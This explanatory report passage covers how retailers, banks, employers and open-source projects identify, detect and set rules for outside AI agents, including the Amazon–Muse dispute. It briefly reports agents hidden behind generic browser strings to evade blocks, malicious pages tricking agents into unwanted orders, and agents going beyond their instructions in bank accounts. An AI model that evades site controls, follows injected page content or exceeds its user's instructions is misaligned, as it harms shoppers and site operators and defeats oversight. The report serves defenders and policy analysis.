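A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a particular web address signed the covered parts of the message. So the retailer can tell that today's agent has the same publisher as last week's, even if its IP address has changed, and can block or slow that publisher's agents.

The signature does not prove that the publisher is honest, or even that it is the company the retailer thinks it is. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like a famous company's and sign every request correctly. A publisher with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at a new one. At an IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland, the colleague who had raised the security concern with Patton, also warned that anyone can copy somebody else's public key onto their own website. The current draft recommends that publishers sign the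 key file with the keys it contains, which someone who had copied a public key could not do, but sites that fetch the file directly can accept one without that signature.

The signature does not identify the shopper. If a publisher uses one key for all its customers, the retailer cannot tell their agents apart by signature. The signature also does not show what the shopper asked for. If she authorised one pair of boots for under £100 and the agent orders ten pairs, the signature on the order is still valid, even if a malicious web page tricked the agent into placing it.

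A publisher can add more information, but the retailer has to trust what the publisher says. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a format for publishers to state who they are, what their agent is for and its expected request rate. The retailer could compare the stated rate with the requests it receives, but it has no similar way to check the stated purpose.

### Showing what the user delegated

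A user delegates to an agent by authorizing it to act in her name within stated limits. A delegation credential records this authorization in a form that a site can check. For example, it might permit a particular agent to buy one pair of boots from a particular account, for at most £100, before Friday. The retailer would check the issuer's signature and then compare the order with the limits.

Without such a credential, an agent often uses the shopper's own login, so the retailer's records show only that she placed the order. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to websites, objects to this in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025). It recommends credentials that identify both the user and the agent acting on her behalf. A site could then tell the two apart in its records and withdraw the agent's access without locking the user out. Permissions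 should get narrower each time one agent hands part of a task to another.

Payment networks have begun to build something similar for shopping. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from October 2025, uses the same HTTP signatures, but the retailer checks them against the keys of agents Visa has approved. The signed request shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can pass on details that help the retailer recognise the customer. This protects against the fraudster's lookalike domain if Visa vets agents well. It doesn't help someone like Scott Shambaugh, whose encounter with an agent involved no payment.

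Even with a perfect credential, the retailer can't be sure that the shopper wants what the agent is buying. An agent with permission to spend £100 on boots could buy the wrong boots for £99 without exceeding that permission. The shopper may also have clicked "yes" without reading the limits she was approving.

No common standard exists yet for carrying a delegation from one organisation to another. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their draft. In their example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by another company, and both sign the request to a retailer. The retailer can see that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. In February 2026, Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP group whether to adopt a separate proposal for distributing keys, which includes a way to delegate through signed tokens. In April,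 a World Wide Web Consortium group discussed another framework, MCPI, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). IETF (2026) records of a July session on OAuth, a standard for letting one service act in a user's account at another, still list a talk on gaps in agent authorisation.

### How many agents identify themselves

The best count comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates through language-model searches, had two experts on China's AI industry check for omissions, and kept the 30 agents that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. Each agent had to plan and act with little supervision, be able to change things in its environment, and handle general tasks. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. In addition, either the agent needed at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing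 site GitHub, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or appear on one of several lists of significant AI companies.

Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demos, and at least one other author reviewed each entry. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only four replied substantively.

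For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI. Some of the 21 may still do so in practice. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to those businesses. Only seven of the agents had stable, published user-agent strings and IP ranges, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

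Those numbers are low partly because of which agents the index includes. Thirteen of the 30 are business-workflow products, and some work mostly inside a company's own databases, where they have little need to identify themselves to an outside shop. The share may well be higher among agents that browse the open web. But the index leaves out agents that take programming skill to set up, whose operators have less reputation to protect and less reason to publish anything.

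A published name also covers only the traffic that carries it. The AI search company Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for two of its systems, but Cloudflare reported finding others that used generic browser strings to get around blocks. (Finding undeclared agents takes other methods, which the next section covers.)

Signing has probably spread since the index was compiled. The *web-bot-auth* guide reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for one of its agents, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check signatures for the websites they serve. If so, a small retailer may not have to build its own checking system. Meunier and Major list free tools for signing and checking, though the list doesn't show how many agents use them.

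Some products are also likely to sign only part of their traffic. When an agent runs in its publisher's cloud, as ChatGPT Agent does, the private key can stay on the publisher's machines. If the agent runs in the shopper's browser, the publisher would have to put a key on her computer, where she or malware could copy it and sign anything in the publisher's name. A product that offers both modes may therefore sign only its cloud traffic, so the retailer can't conclude from a missing signature that a request did not come from that publisher's agent.

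### The privacy objection

At the Montréal meeting, so many participants questioned the whole project that the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to asking what problem the group was trying to solve. The IETF (2025) minutes record a worry about Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, which might send a bot to see what prices a shop shows to an anonymous visitor. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Eric Rescorla said that anonymous browsing was good and he did not want to kill it. He wanted the group to protect sites from heavy traffic without enabling them to single out particular bots.

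*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives further examples. Government sites might block bots that track police activity, and employers or landlords might block bots that look for discrimination. The boot retailer might block price-comparison agents, which would hurt the shopper even if her agent had never caused trouble.

Users' privacy is also at risk if the identifier can be traced to them. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents state their identity, the human they represent and their purpose in every request. In return, they want websites to give agents the same access as their users, and to limit agents' traffic rather than block them all. But a shop that now sees an anonymous visitor looking at boots would learn who she is and what she intends to buy before she had chosen to identify herself. If her agent used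 the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of her.

Meunier and Major propose identifying the provider but not the user. They advise that a key represent a company, role or service, because a key belonging to one person would expose her and let sites track her. This works fairly well for a large provider. A retailer learns that the request came from OpenAI's agent, for example, but the shopper could be any one of millions of users. It works badly for someone who runs her own agent and publishes a key on her own website, because identifying the provider then identifies her. It doesn't help Consumer Reports either, because the organisation needs to hide who the provider is.

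They also point out that signing is voluntary and that a missing signature is no evidence of bad intent. The protocol does make signing optional, but bots will have little choice if sites start turning away unsigned visitors. Several people in Montréal feared a similar outcome. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputation built up over time could concentrate the market in a few established bots. Daniel Gillmor expected that bots and sites would keep trying to outwit each other anyway, and that signatures would mainly give wealthy providers preferential access.

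Rescorla and Barnes propose to hide the provider as well. The agent's operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets its conditions, such as being a registered company, and issues an endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the agent has a valid endorsement from that anchor and hasn't already used it at that site in the current period. The site then issues the agent a credential valid for a limited number of visits. This lets the site cap each agent's traffic without knowing who operates the agent or linking its visits.

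This privacy prevents the site from keeping a list of banned agents or auditing any one agent's actions. The anchor knows who registered, but it can't match a visit to a registration. So it could not act as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested, and nobody could use the credential to find the operator of an agent that had done harm. If registration were cheap, one operator could collect many credentials and exceed the cap. Attackers who try out stolen passwords would also be harder to spot. The privacy is incomplete too, because IP addresses can still identify an agent. Rescorla and Barnes describe the design as early work that has not had much security analysis.

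The working group has made time for the objection. The agenda for its July meeting gave the signed and the anonymous proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026), though the group adopted the signed one in September. The two could also serve different purposes. An agent that only reads public prices could reasonably show an anonymous credential, since the retailer mainly needs to control how many pages it loads. At the checkout the retailer has the shopper's name and address anyway, so the publisher's signature exposes little more about her and gives the retailer someone to complain to.

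## Detecting agents that do not declare themselves

An unsigned request that names Chrome as its browser may come from a shopper or from her agent, and the boot retailer has to use other evidence to tell which. It will probably have to do this often. Arkose Labs, which sells tools for detecting agents, says that personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions*. The company published this figure with a product launch and gave no method, but it is consistent with the Agent Index, where one agent in 30 signed its requests.

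### What a website can observe

The retailer's first evidence comes before any page loads, when the visitor's software sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of that list help identify the software. The headers of each request provide more evidence, and sometimes they are inconsistent about which browser is in use. These signals arrive almost immediately, but many agents control an ordinary browser and so send much the same signals as a person using it.

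Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read details such as the screen size, fonts and time zone, which together make up a browser fingerprint. This mostly describes the computer, whoever is using it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. Three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. A classifier that used only browser fingerprints reached an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines how many of a group the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1.)

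Behaviour over the session was much more revealing. The students typed slowly and unevenly and moved the mouse pointer continuously across the page. The agents pasted their text or entered it far faster than a person could, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. The F1 score rose to 0.999 with behaviour alone. But the classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute if it also used the browser fingerprint. A shop usually has a minute to observe a visitor before checkout, but an agent that only copies prices may have finished by then.

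Widely used defences did worse. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it declared its name. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because Wang and colleagues had trained their classifier on the same seven agents and did not test Cloudflare's paid products. But *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of defences, including CAPTCHAs and computational puzzles, and some of its six agents got past all of them. Combining network, header and browser signals still distinguished all six from people and from one another.

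### Known agents and new ones

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers on a test site. The agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and each visited the site 30 times. The site's five tasks were meant to separate agents that look at a picture of the page from agents that read its code. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and a quiz had hidden labels that did not match the visible answers.

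Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on 29 of each agent's 30 visits, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every visit had served as a test. The classifier identified the visitor correctly in 77% of cases from connection settings, 82% from headers and 86% from the timing of requests. It was right every time when it used behaviour, with or without the other signals. The behavioural test left out the crawlers, because they don't run the script that records behaviour. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had such similar connection settings and headers that the classifier never recognised Gemini from either. A site that wants to act early has less data to use, and after three requests the combined signals gave an F1 score of just over 0.6.

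The 100% score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a real shop. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in all 30 visits, which may have helped the classifier because its behavioural data included which pages a visitor had opened. To protect their privacy, the human participants used the researchers' laptop, whereas a shop's customers use thousands of different devices. And because only 30 people took part, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10% despite the perfect score.

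Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on agents or agent versions that it had not seen in training, and they expect its accuracy to fall as agents change. Wang and colleagues' classifier also covers only known agents, but they tested how it handled an unfamiliar task by training it on two of their three tasks and testing it on the third. The F1 score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the classifier used behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 when it also used browser fingerprints.

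The best evidence on unseen agents comes from a study of a slightly different problem, identifying which model is driving an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models from their clicks, scrolls and timing, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. They then left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could tell that it was new. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, most models scored above 0.6 and the highest reached 0.84, but one scored 0.38 on one of the tests. When they tested the same models with different software around them, identification fell almost to chance, though it largely recovered after training on both kinds of software.

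Methods for telling agents from people may work better on unseen agents than methods for telling models apart, because none of the agents Wang and colleagues tested moved a pointer the way the students did. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) also reports an F1 score of 0.81 with unseen agents included, but it used the encrypted traffic between users and their agents, which a retailer can't see.

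Detection can get worse when operators try to avoid it. Fayolle and colleagues found that ready-made stealth features often made agents easier to spot, but in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, a simple change to the agents' behaviour made an existing classifier much less accurate. Retraining on the changed behaviour restored most of the accuracy, but a defender can retrain only after collecting examples and working out which visits they came from. Kang and colleagues left tests against evasion to future work. Ordinary updates also make detection harder, though to a lesser degree. For example, ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data.

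All this retraining favours large companies. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that reliable detection generally needs large and varied datasets, which gives an advantage to providers that see a lot of web traffic. A boot retailer will probably buy a detector rather than build one, and will then rely on the vendor's judgement about which of the retailer's customers look human.

### An agent inside a customer's session

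Most of these signals become weaker when the agent runs on the shopper's own computer, because the request comes from her home IP address and her usual browser, where she is already logged in. She may also choose the boots herself and let the agent fill in the delivery form, so neither "human" nor "agent" describes the whole session.

The same agent can be easy or hard to detect depending on where it runs. OpenAI's Dots signs its requests when it works from OpenAI's cloud but not when it uses the customer's computer, according to Brent Maynard, a senior director at Akamai, which sells bot detection.

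Even a perfect detector, like a valid signature, would not show what the shopper had asked for. Maynard, whose employer sells detection, says that banks have the same problem with agents inside customers' accounts, and calls it a real gap that they cannot close by buying a product.

When a site loosens its detection to let customers' agents through, it also lets in more malicious software, but tightening detection blocks purchases that customers wanted. According to Maynard, shoppers already complain that their agents can't finish an order, usually because a general anti-bot system stopped the agents. Exempting agents that the site recognises is also risky, because other software can imitate their headers and behaviour to get the same exemption.

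### Agents on an organisation's own computers

An employer can look for agents in places that a website cannot, because it owns the laptops. It may still be an outsider to the agents on them, since an employee can install a coding agent, or write a simple one in a few dozen lines of code, without telling the IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) divides this software into nine classes and describes the traces each leaves on a Windows computer. It covers six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and history of past use.

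| Class | Strong evidence | Weak or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents, such as Claude Code | Identity, processes, connections, configuration, history | Installation weak |
| Desktop agents, such as Claude Desktop | Identity, connections, installation, configuration, history | Processes weak |
| AI code editors, such as Cursor | Identity, connections, installation, configuration, history | Processes weak |
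| Assistants inside a code editor, such as GitHub Copilot | Connections, installation, configuration | Identity, processes and history weak |
| Programs that run a model locally, such as Ollama | All six | None |
| AI browsers and browser extensions, such as Comet | Identity, installation, history | Processes and configuration weak; connections not used |
| Frameworks for building agents, such as CrewAI | Connections, installation | Processes and configuration weak; identity and history missing |
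| Home-made agents | Processes, connections | Configuration weak; identity, installation and history missing |
| Supporting software, such as servers that give agents tools | Processes, configuration | Identity, connections and installation weak; history missing |

Home-made agents are difficult to detect. An inventory of installed software shows only the general-purpose program that runs the agent's script, such as Python, which many employees use for other things. Rules that look only at processes and the pattern of connections are not enough either, because they cannot distinguish an agent from what Canale and Soulis call its "behavioural twin", a program that does exactly what the agent does but connects to an ordinary service instead of a language model. Their free program, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which service is at the other end. For agents without a product name, it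 looks for a process that both contacts a model and runs commands on the computer.

Agent Detector was tested in five runs on one laptop, with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which behaved like agents. It found all 12 agents in most runs and raised no false alarms. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour found nine and ten of the agents, and each wrongly flagged four harmless workloads, including all three that behaved like agents.

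Canale and Soulis warn that these results overstate how well their program works. They had corrected it after seeing it fail on some of the same cases, and it detected two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. It also scanned within seconds of each agent starting, whereas in normal use it scans once an hour. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked in short bursts, they caught it 15 times. The program found nothing in a separate set of three hard cases, one of which was an agent that had finished before the scan. Nobody has yet measured the program's errors across a real company's computers.

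Agent Detector shows the employee a notice listing the agents it found and the company's policy, and records that she accepted it, but does not block anything. Any program running under her account could create the same record, so it doesn't prove that she read the notice. Scanning also raises a privacy problem, because hourly results add up to a timeline of when she works with an agent. EU data-protection law limits employers to the data they need, and in France a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing such monitoring.

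### How many flags are right

Most sessions on a website may still be human, in which case even a small false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose, for illustration, that the boot retailer has 1,000,000 sessions in a month, 2% of them by agents, and that its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the humans.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
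| Agents flagged, out of 20,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| People flagged, out of 980,000 | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 95% |

A detector that correctly classifies 99% of humans is therefore wrong in one of every three flags. If agents made up only 0.2% of sessions, the same detector would flag 1,800 agents and 9,980 people, and only 15% of its flags would be right. The second column also slightly overstates how many agents would be caught, since adjusting a detector to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more agents. No vendor or study mentioned here has shown a false-alarm rate of 0.1% among ordinary shoppers. The people most at risk of a false alarm may be those who use a computer in an unusual way, such as customers whose password manager or accessibility software fills in forms.

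If the retailer blocks every flagged session at the 1% error rate, it turns away 9,800 people, as well as agents that were buying boots for real customers. If it asks for confirmation instead, those people lose a few seconds each, and a shopper whose agent is doing what she wanted can approve the order. So at this error rate, it is reasonable to ask for confirmation but hard to justify blocking. At 0.1%, blocking is easier to justify for an action that would be hard to undo.

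Confirmation works only if the question reaches a person. Arkose Labs' chief executive says that agents can pass authentication steps built for people, and the company plans to sell a way to check that a person has approved a sensitive step. A message to the shopper's phone is safer than a button on the page, which the agent could click, or a code sent to an inbox that the agent can read. The detector also misses 2,000 agents in both columns, and the retailer will never ask them to confirm. To prevent an accidental order for 500 pairs, the retailer needs a limit that applies to every customer.

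## Deciding what an outside agent may do

Once the boot retailer has recognised an agent, it has to decide what the agent may do. It can treat the agent like any other customer, turn it away, or choose something in between. It can have one rule for looking at boots and another for changing the delivery address.

| Policy | What speaks for it | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Customers can use any agent they like, and the retailer has nothing to build | Disputed orders, returns and unwanted payments |
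| Block | Prevents mistakes by every agent the retailer recognises | Customers buy elsewhere; agents pass themselves off as people |
| Read-only access | The agent can compare prices or check an order but can't spend money | Customers hand over their passwords so that the agent can do the rest; private data leaks |
| Limits by action | Caps the damage, even from undetected agents if the limits cover everyone | Strings of orders just under the limit; complaints from people with good reason to exceed it |
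| Human approval for sensitive steps | The agent does the work and the customer decides at the point that matters | Abandoned orders; customers who approve everything unread |
| Separate interface for agents | The retailer knows it is dealing with an agent and grants only certain permissions | Agents keep using the ordinary pages |

### Why robots.txt fits shopping agents badly

Websites have long used a public text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy pages in bulk, what parts of the site to leave alone. The file names the crawlers it applies to. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file, which then covered crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). The file is only a request, and a crawler's owner can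 ignore it.

The request in robots.txt may not cover a shopping agent. A shopper who sends her agent to a single page of boots can argue that it is acting as her browser, and browsers don't check robots.txt. The retailer can reply that the agent, unlike a browser, chooses the boots and pays for them.

Even an agent that obeyed the file would learn little about what the retailer allows. The retailer can name a program and specify which parts of the site it may visit, but can't write "look but don't order", "one pair only" or "ask the customer first". An agent that presents itself as Chrome also matches none of the names in the file. Amazon's file had covered Meta's bots for a year when Meta released a shopping agent, but Amazon still had to ask Meta directly to keep the agent away.

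Platforms therefore put their rules for agents into contracts. Since 4 March 2026, Amazon has required sellers' automated tools to identify themselves and to stop when it tells them to. Despite its title, EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* (2026) describes rules that allow agents conditional access. eBay's rules of 20 February prohibit bots that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*.

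### Amazon shuts out Muse

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, and where a shop has no interface for software, it uses the website as a person would. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Meta declined, and on the night of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who tried to use Muse saw messages saying that it broke Amazon's terms.

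The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) reports Amazon's claims that Muse doesn't identify itself, can reach customers' account pages and order histories, and appears to capture and store their login details. Meta says that it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them. Both could be right about the passwords, because Meta can store them without the model reading them. Amazon's complaint about identification seems stronger, because a platform can't set terms for an agent it can't recognise.

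Amazon also argues that a service should buy from other businesses only if they have agreed to take part, as food-delivery apps ordinarily do. Its own Buy for Me agent identifies itself, but brands that don't want to take part have to opt out. To meet the standard it sets for Muse, Amazon would have to ask the boot retailer's permission before sending the first order.

Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out as well. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent may buy without its user seeing a single ad. By late November the two companies were discussing an end to the block, with ads and search as the main issues, according to Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*. This suggests that security was never the whole objection. (Amazon had already sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, and the next section covers whether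 the law lets a platform exclude an agent that a user has chosen.)

The block probably costs Amazon little so far, because only 8% of US shoppers buy through agents, according to a Salesforce report cited in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), a Reuters article. But Reuters also saw a shop lose a sale when it gave Muse $200 in November to buy presents for five invented relatives. Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, a cosmetics chain, then bought from Sephora instead. Ulta was a Muse partner and wanted such orders, but said that its automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests. Meta denies that Ulta was blocking Muse. A retailer that decides to admit an agent should therefore place a test order through it, because the retailer's bot defences may still block it.

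Walmart and Best Buy have also signed up as partners, and Shopify, whose software runs many smaller shops, lets Muse complete purchases. Amazon can keep refusing longer than most retailers because many shoppers will go to its site anyway. A boot retailer that sells the same brands as its rivals would find that harder.

### The banks separate reading from paying

Banks face a harder version of the problem because customers often can't get a transfer back, whereas they can return a pair of boots. On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he told analysts, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through companies such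 as Plaid that connect apps to bank accounts. They can't send money or pay bills, and JPMorgan has given no date for changing that.

Other institutions drew the line in different places.

- Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Like JPMorgan, it allows limited read-only access through certain data-sharing companies.
- Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks Muse and other agents that try to log in. It is building a connection through which agents could check balances and do research but not move money.
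- Bank of America is restricting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they make. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent companies on ways to trace funds, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).
- Wells Fargo has not imposed an outright block. Its terms from 24 November say that customers use agents at their own risk.

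The security argument for these limits is good. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all her permissions, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out. If she also gives it the one-time codes sent to her phone, the second security check is useless.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Axios reported on 22 October that agents had tried to go beyond their instructions in customers' accounts, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money this way. Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts a week. That may mean few people use agents for banking, or that Schwab misses the agents that look most like customers. Some agents had also contacted banks' call centres. It is not clear from the reports whether they did so because they couldn't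 use the website, but a bank that blocks agents from one channel has to monitor the others too.

Banks also profit from customers' inertia. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash to an account paying 3.3% or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined profits. A ban on agents moving money prevents disastrous mistakes, but it also prevents sensible switches to better accounts. It will be easier to tell whether a bank's motive is security or profit once banks have secure ways to confirm a transfer. A bank that still refused transfers its customers had personally approved would struggle to justify this on security grounds.

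Several banks have also made customers responsible for what an agent does if it gets through. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Citi, PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms in November. Citi's customers are responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, but they take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. Customers need a reason to be careful with their passwords, but a bank that doesn't pay for an agent's mistakes has less reason to catch them, even though it is better placed than most customers to notice an odd payment.

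### The precedent of shared bank passwords

Budgeting apps raised a similar problem years ago. Companies called aggregators asked people for their bank passwords, logged in as them and copied their transactions off the screen, a practice called screen scraping. Banks objected for much the same reasons as they do now. Many banks have since moved this traffic to dedicated interfaces, where the customer signs in with the bank and the app gets a token that gives access only to certain data. The customer can cancel the token without changing her password.

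The argument over who controls access continued after the change. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to provide such interfaces for free. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the bureau is now reconsidering the rule. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, JPMorgan moved to charge for access in 2025 after finding that only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions, and the dispute ended in a paid agreement with Plaid.

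The lesson about passwords applies well to agents. If agents have a safer way to get access that does what customers want, banks can reasonably close the old one. The lesson about money probably applies too, since whoever runs the interface can charge for using it.

The comparison is weaker for payments. An aggregator mostly repeated the same request, and if it copied the wrong balance, the customer still had her money. An agent chooses its next step, and a malicious web page can influence the choice. Banks could also negotiate with a fairly small number of aggregators, whereas anyone can run a self-hosted agent. And a bank that let aggregators read data did not lose deposits through the same interface.

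For payments, a better model may be the mandate a company gives its bank, which specifies who may act on its account, up to what amount, and when a second person must approve. Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat proposes a digital version for agents. It would give the bank limits to enforce, but it wouldn't make the agent accountable in the way an employee is, who can lose her job or be taken to court for abusing a mandate. A mandate for an agent would therefore also have to name a person or company that is responsible for the agent.

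### A separate entrance for agents

Meta, whose agent Amazon had just shut out, is developing such an entrance with Sierra, a customer-service AI company. They published a first draft of their Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, in October. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, an agent starts at a company's website, where it finds out what the company offers to agents. As a guest, it might ask whether the boots are in stock. Before it can do anything in an account, the customer must sign in and choose whether to give it read-only access or let it make changes. The company decides whether the visiting agent then uses web pages, a software interface or the company's own agent.

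Many tasks need finer limits than a choice between reading and changing. A shopper who wants her agent to order boots may not want it to replace her saved card. The partners list limits on specific actions only as a possible addition, but vendors already offer them. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a Descope product that can let an agent place orders while keeping it out of payment settings. An agent that found a flight overnight could hold the fare until the customer approved it on her phone in the morning. The article is a product announcement, so it shows what Descope intends, not how well the controls work.

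If the separate interface offers fewer products or higher prices than the website, shoppers will want their agents to use the ordinary pages, where the retailer may mistake them for people. Blocking every agent that identifies itself creates the same incentive.

### When approval is worth the trouble

In this invented example, agents make 3,000 payments a month at a bank. Customers did not want six of these payments (0.2%), which cost $800 each on average. If the bank asks customers to approve each payment, they spend 20 seconds on each and stop 80% of the unwanted ones.

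| Policy | Expected monthly loss | Burden on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every payment | $4,800 | No extra steps |
| Ask for approval | $960 | About 17 hours in total |
| Block agents | $0 | 2,994 wanted payments to make by hand |

Approval prevents $3,840 of losses and takes $500 worth of customers' time, if an hour of their time is worth $30, so it is clearly better than allowing everything. Blocking also prevents the remaining $960, but customers lose whatever the agents were doing for them. At $30 an hour, blocking is better than approval only if an agent saves less than about a minute per payment.

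Asking for approval would cost more than it saved if fewer than about one payment in 3,800 were unwanted, or if the average loss were below about $104. A bank could therefore skip approval for small payments to someone the customer has paid before, if it also capped the daily total. Approval would also not be worthwhile if it caught only 10% of unwanted payments, which could happen if customers got used to tapping "yes".

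Blocking makes more sense when losses are larger. If the average loss were $8,000, requiring approval would still leave $9,600 a month in losses, and an agent would have to save nearly seven minutes per payment to make approval better than blocking. Averages can also be misleading, because unwanted payments may come in bursts. If an attacker found a way to manipulate a popular agent, a bank that normally saw six bad payments a month could get hundreds in an afternoon. The bank would need a way to pause that agent's payments, whatever its usual policy.

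The policy that is best for everyone together may not be best for the bank. If the bank's terms put all the losses on customers, approval saves it nothing. Suppose also that ten of the wanted payments each month move $20,000 each to a better savings account elsewhere, and that the bank had been earning 3% a year on that money. Each month's transfers would lose the bank $6,000 over the following year, more than the $4,800 that unwanted payments cost in a month. Approval wouldn't prevent this, because customers would approve the transfers. The bank would then have a reason to block agents even though its customers would be better off with approval.

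### Sites without a security team

A small shop can't build a detector or negotiate with Meta, so its best option is usually to limit what any customer can do, whether human or machine. It can cap the number of items in an order, hold unusually large orders for a day, and phone the customer before changing the delivery address on an expensive order. These rules also catch ordinary fraud and typing mistakes. They delay some honest customers, but the shop can reduce this by applying the rules only to orders on which it couldn't afford a loss.

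The shop should also find out what its hosting or e-commerce company has already decided about agents. A business on Shopify may be receiving orders from Muse without having chosen to. If the only problem is that agents slow the site down, the hosting company can often limit how many pages one visitor loads per minute.

Volunteer projects are mostly short of people's time. Matplotlib requires every contribution to have a human who understands the code. Nobody can reliably check this, but the rule is still useful because a maintainer can ask one question about a change and close it if the answer is poor. A project can also limit how many unreviewed changes a newcomer may have open. On GitHub, maintainers can temporarily restrict comments and contributions to people who have contributed before, and can require approval before a stranger's code runs on the project's automated test machines.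 Blocking newcomers is best kept for emergencies, since these projects depend on help from strangers.

None of this would have stopped the article about Scott Shambaugh, which the agent published on a site that Matplotlib did not control.

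## Whether a platform may lawfully exclude a user's agent

Amazon used its own software to block Muse in September 2026, without needing a judge's permission. This works as long as Amazon can recognise the agent. An agent from the AI search company Perplexity had been harder to keep out because it looked like an ordinary browser, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents can legally access online platforms for their users, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The court ruled against Amazon on a narrow point, and the case was ongoing in December 2026.

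### From the complaint to the March injunction

According to Amazon, as summarised by Retail Insight Network, the dispute began in November 2024 with a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity's later product, the Comet browser, uses the customer's own account instead. Comet's optional AI feature, the Assistant, can search for products and buy them.

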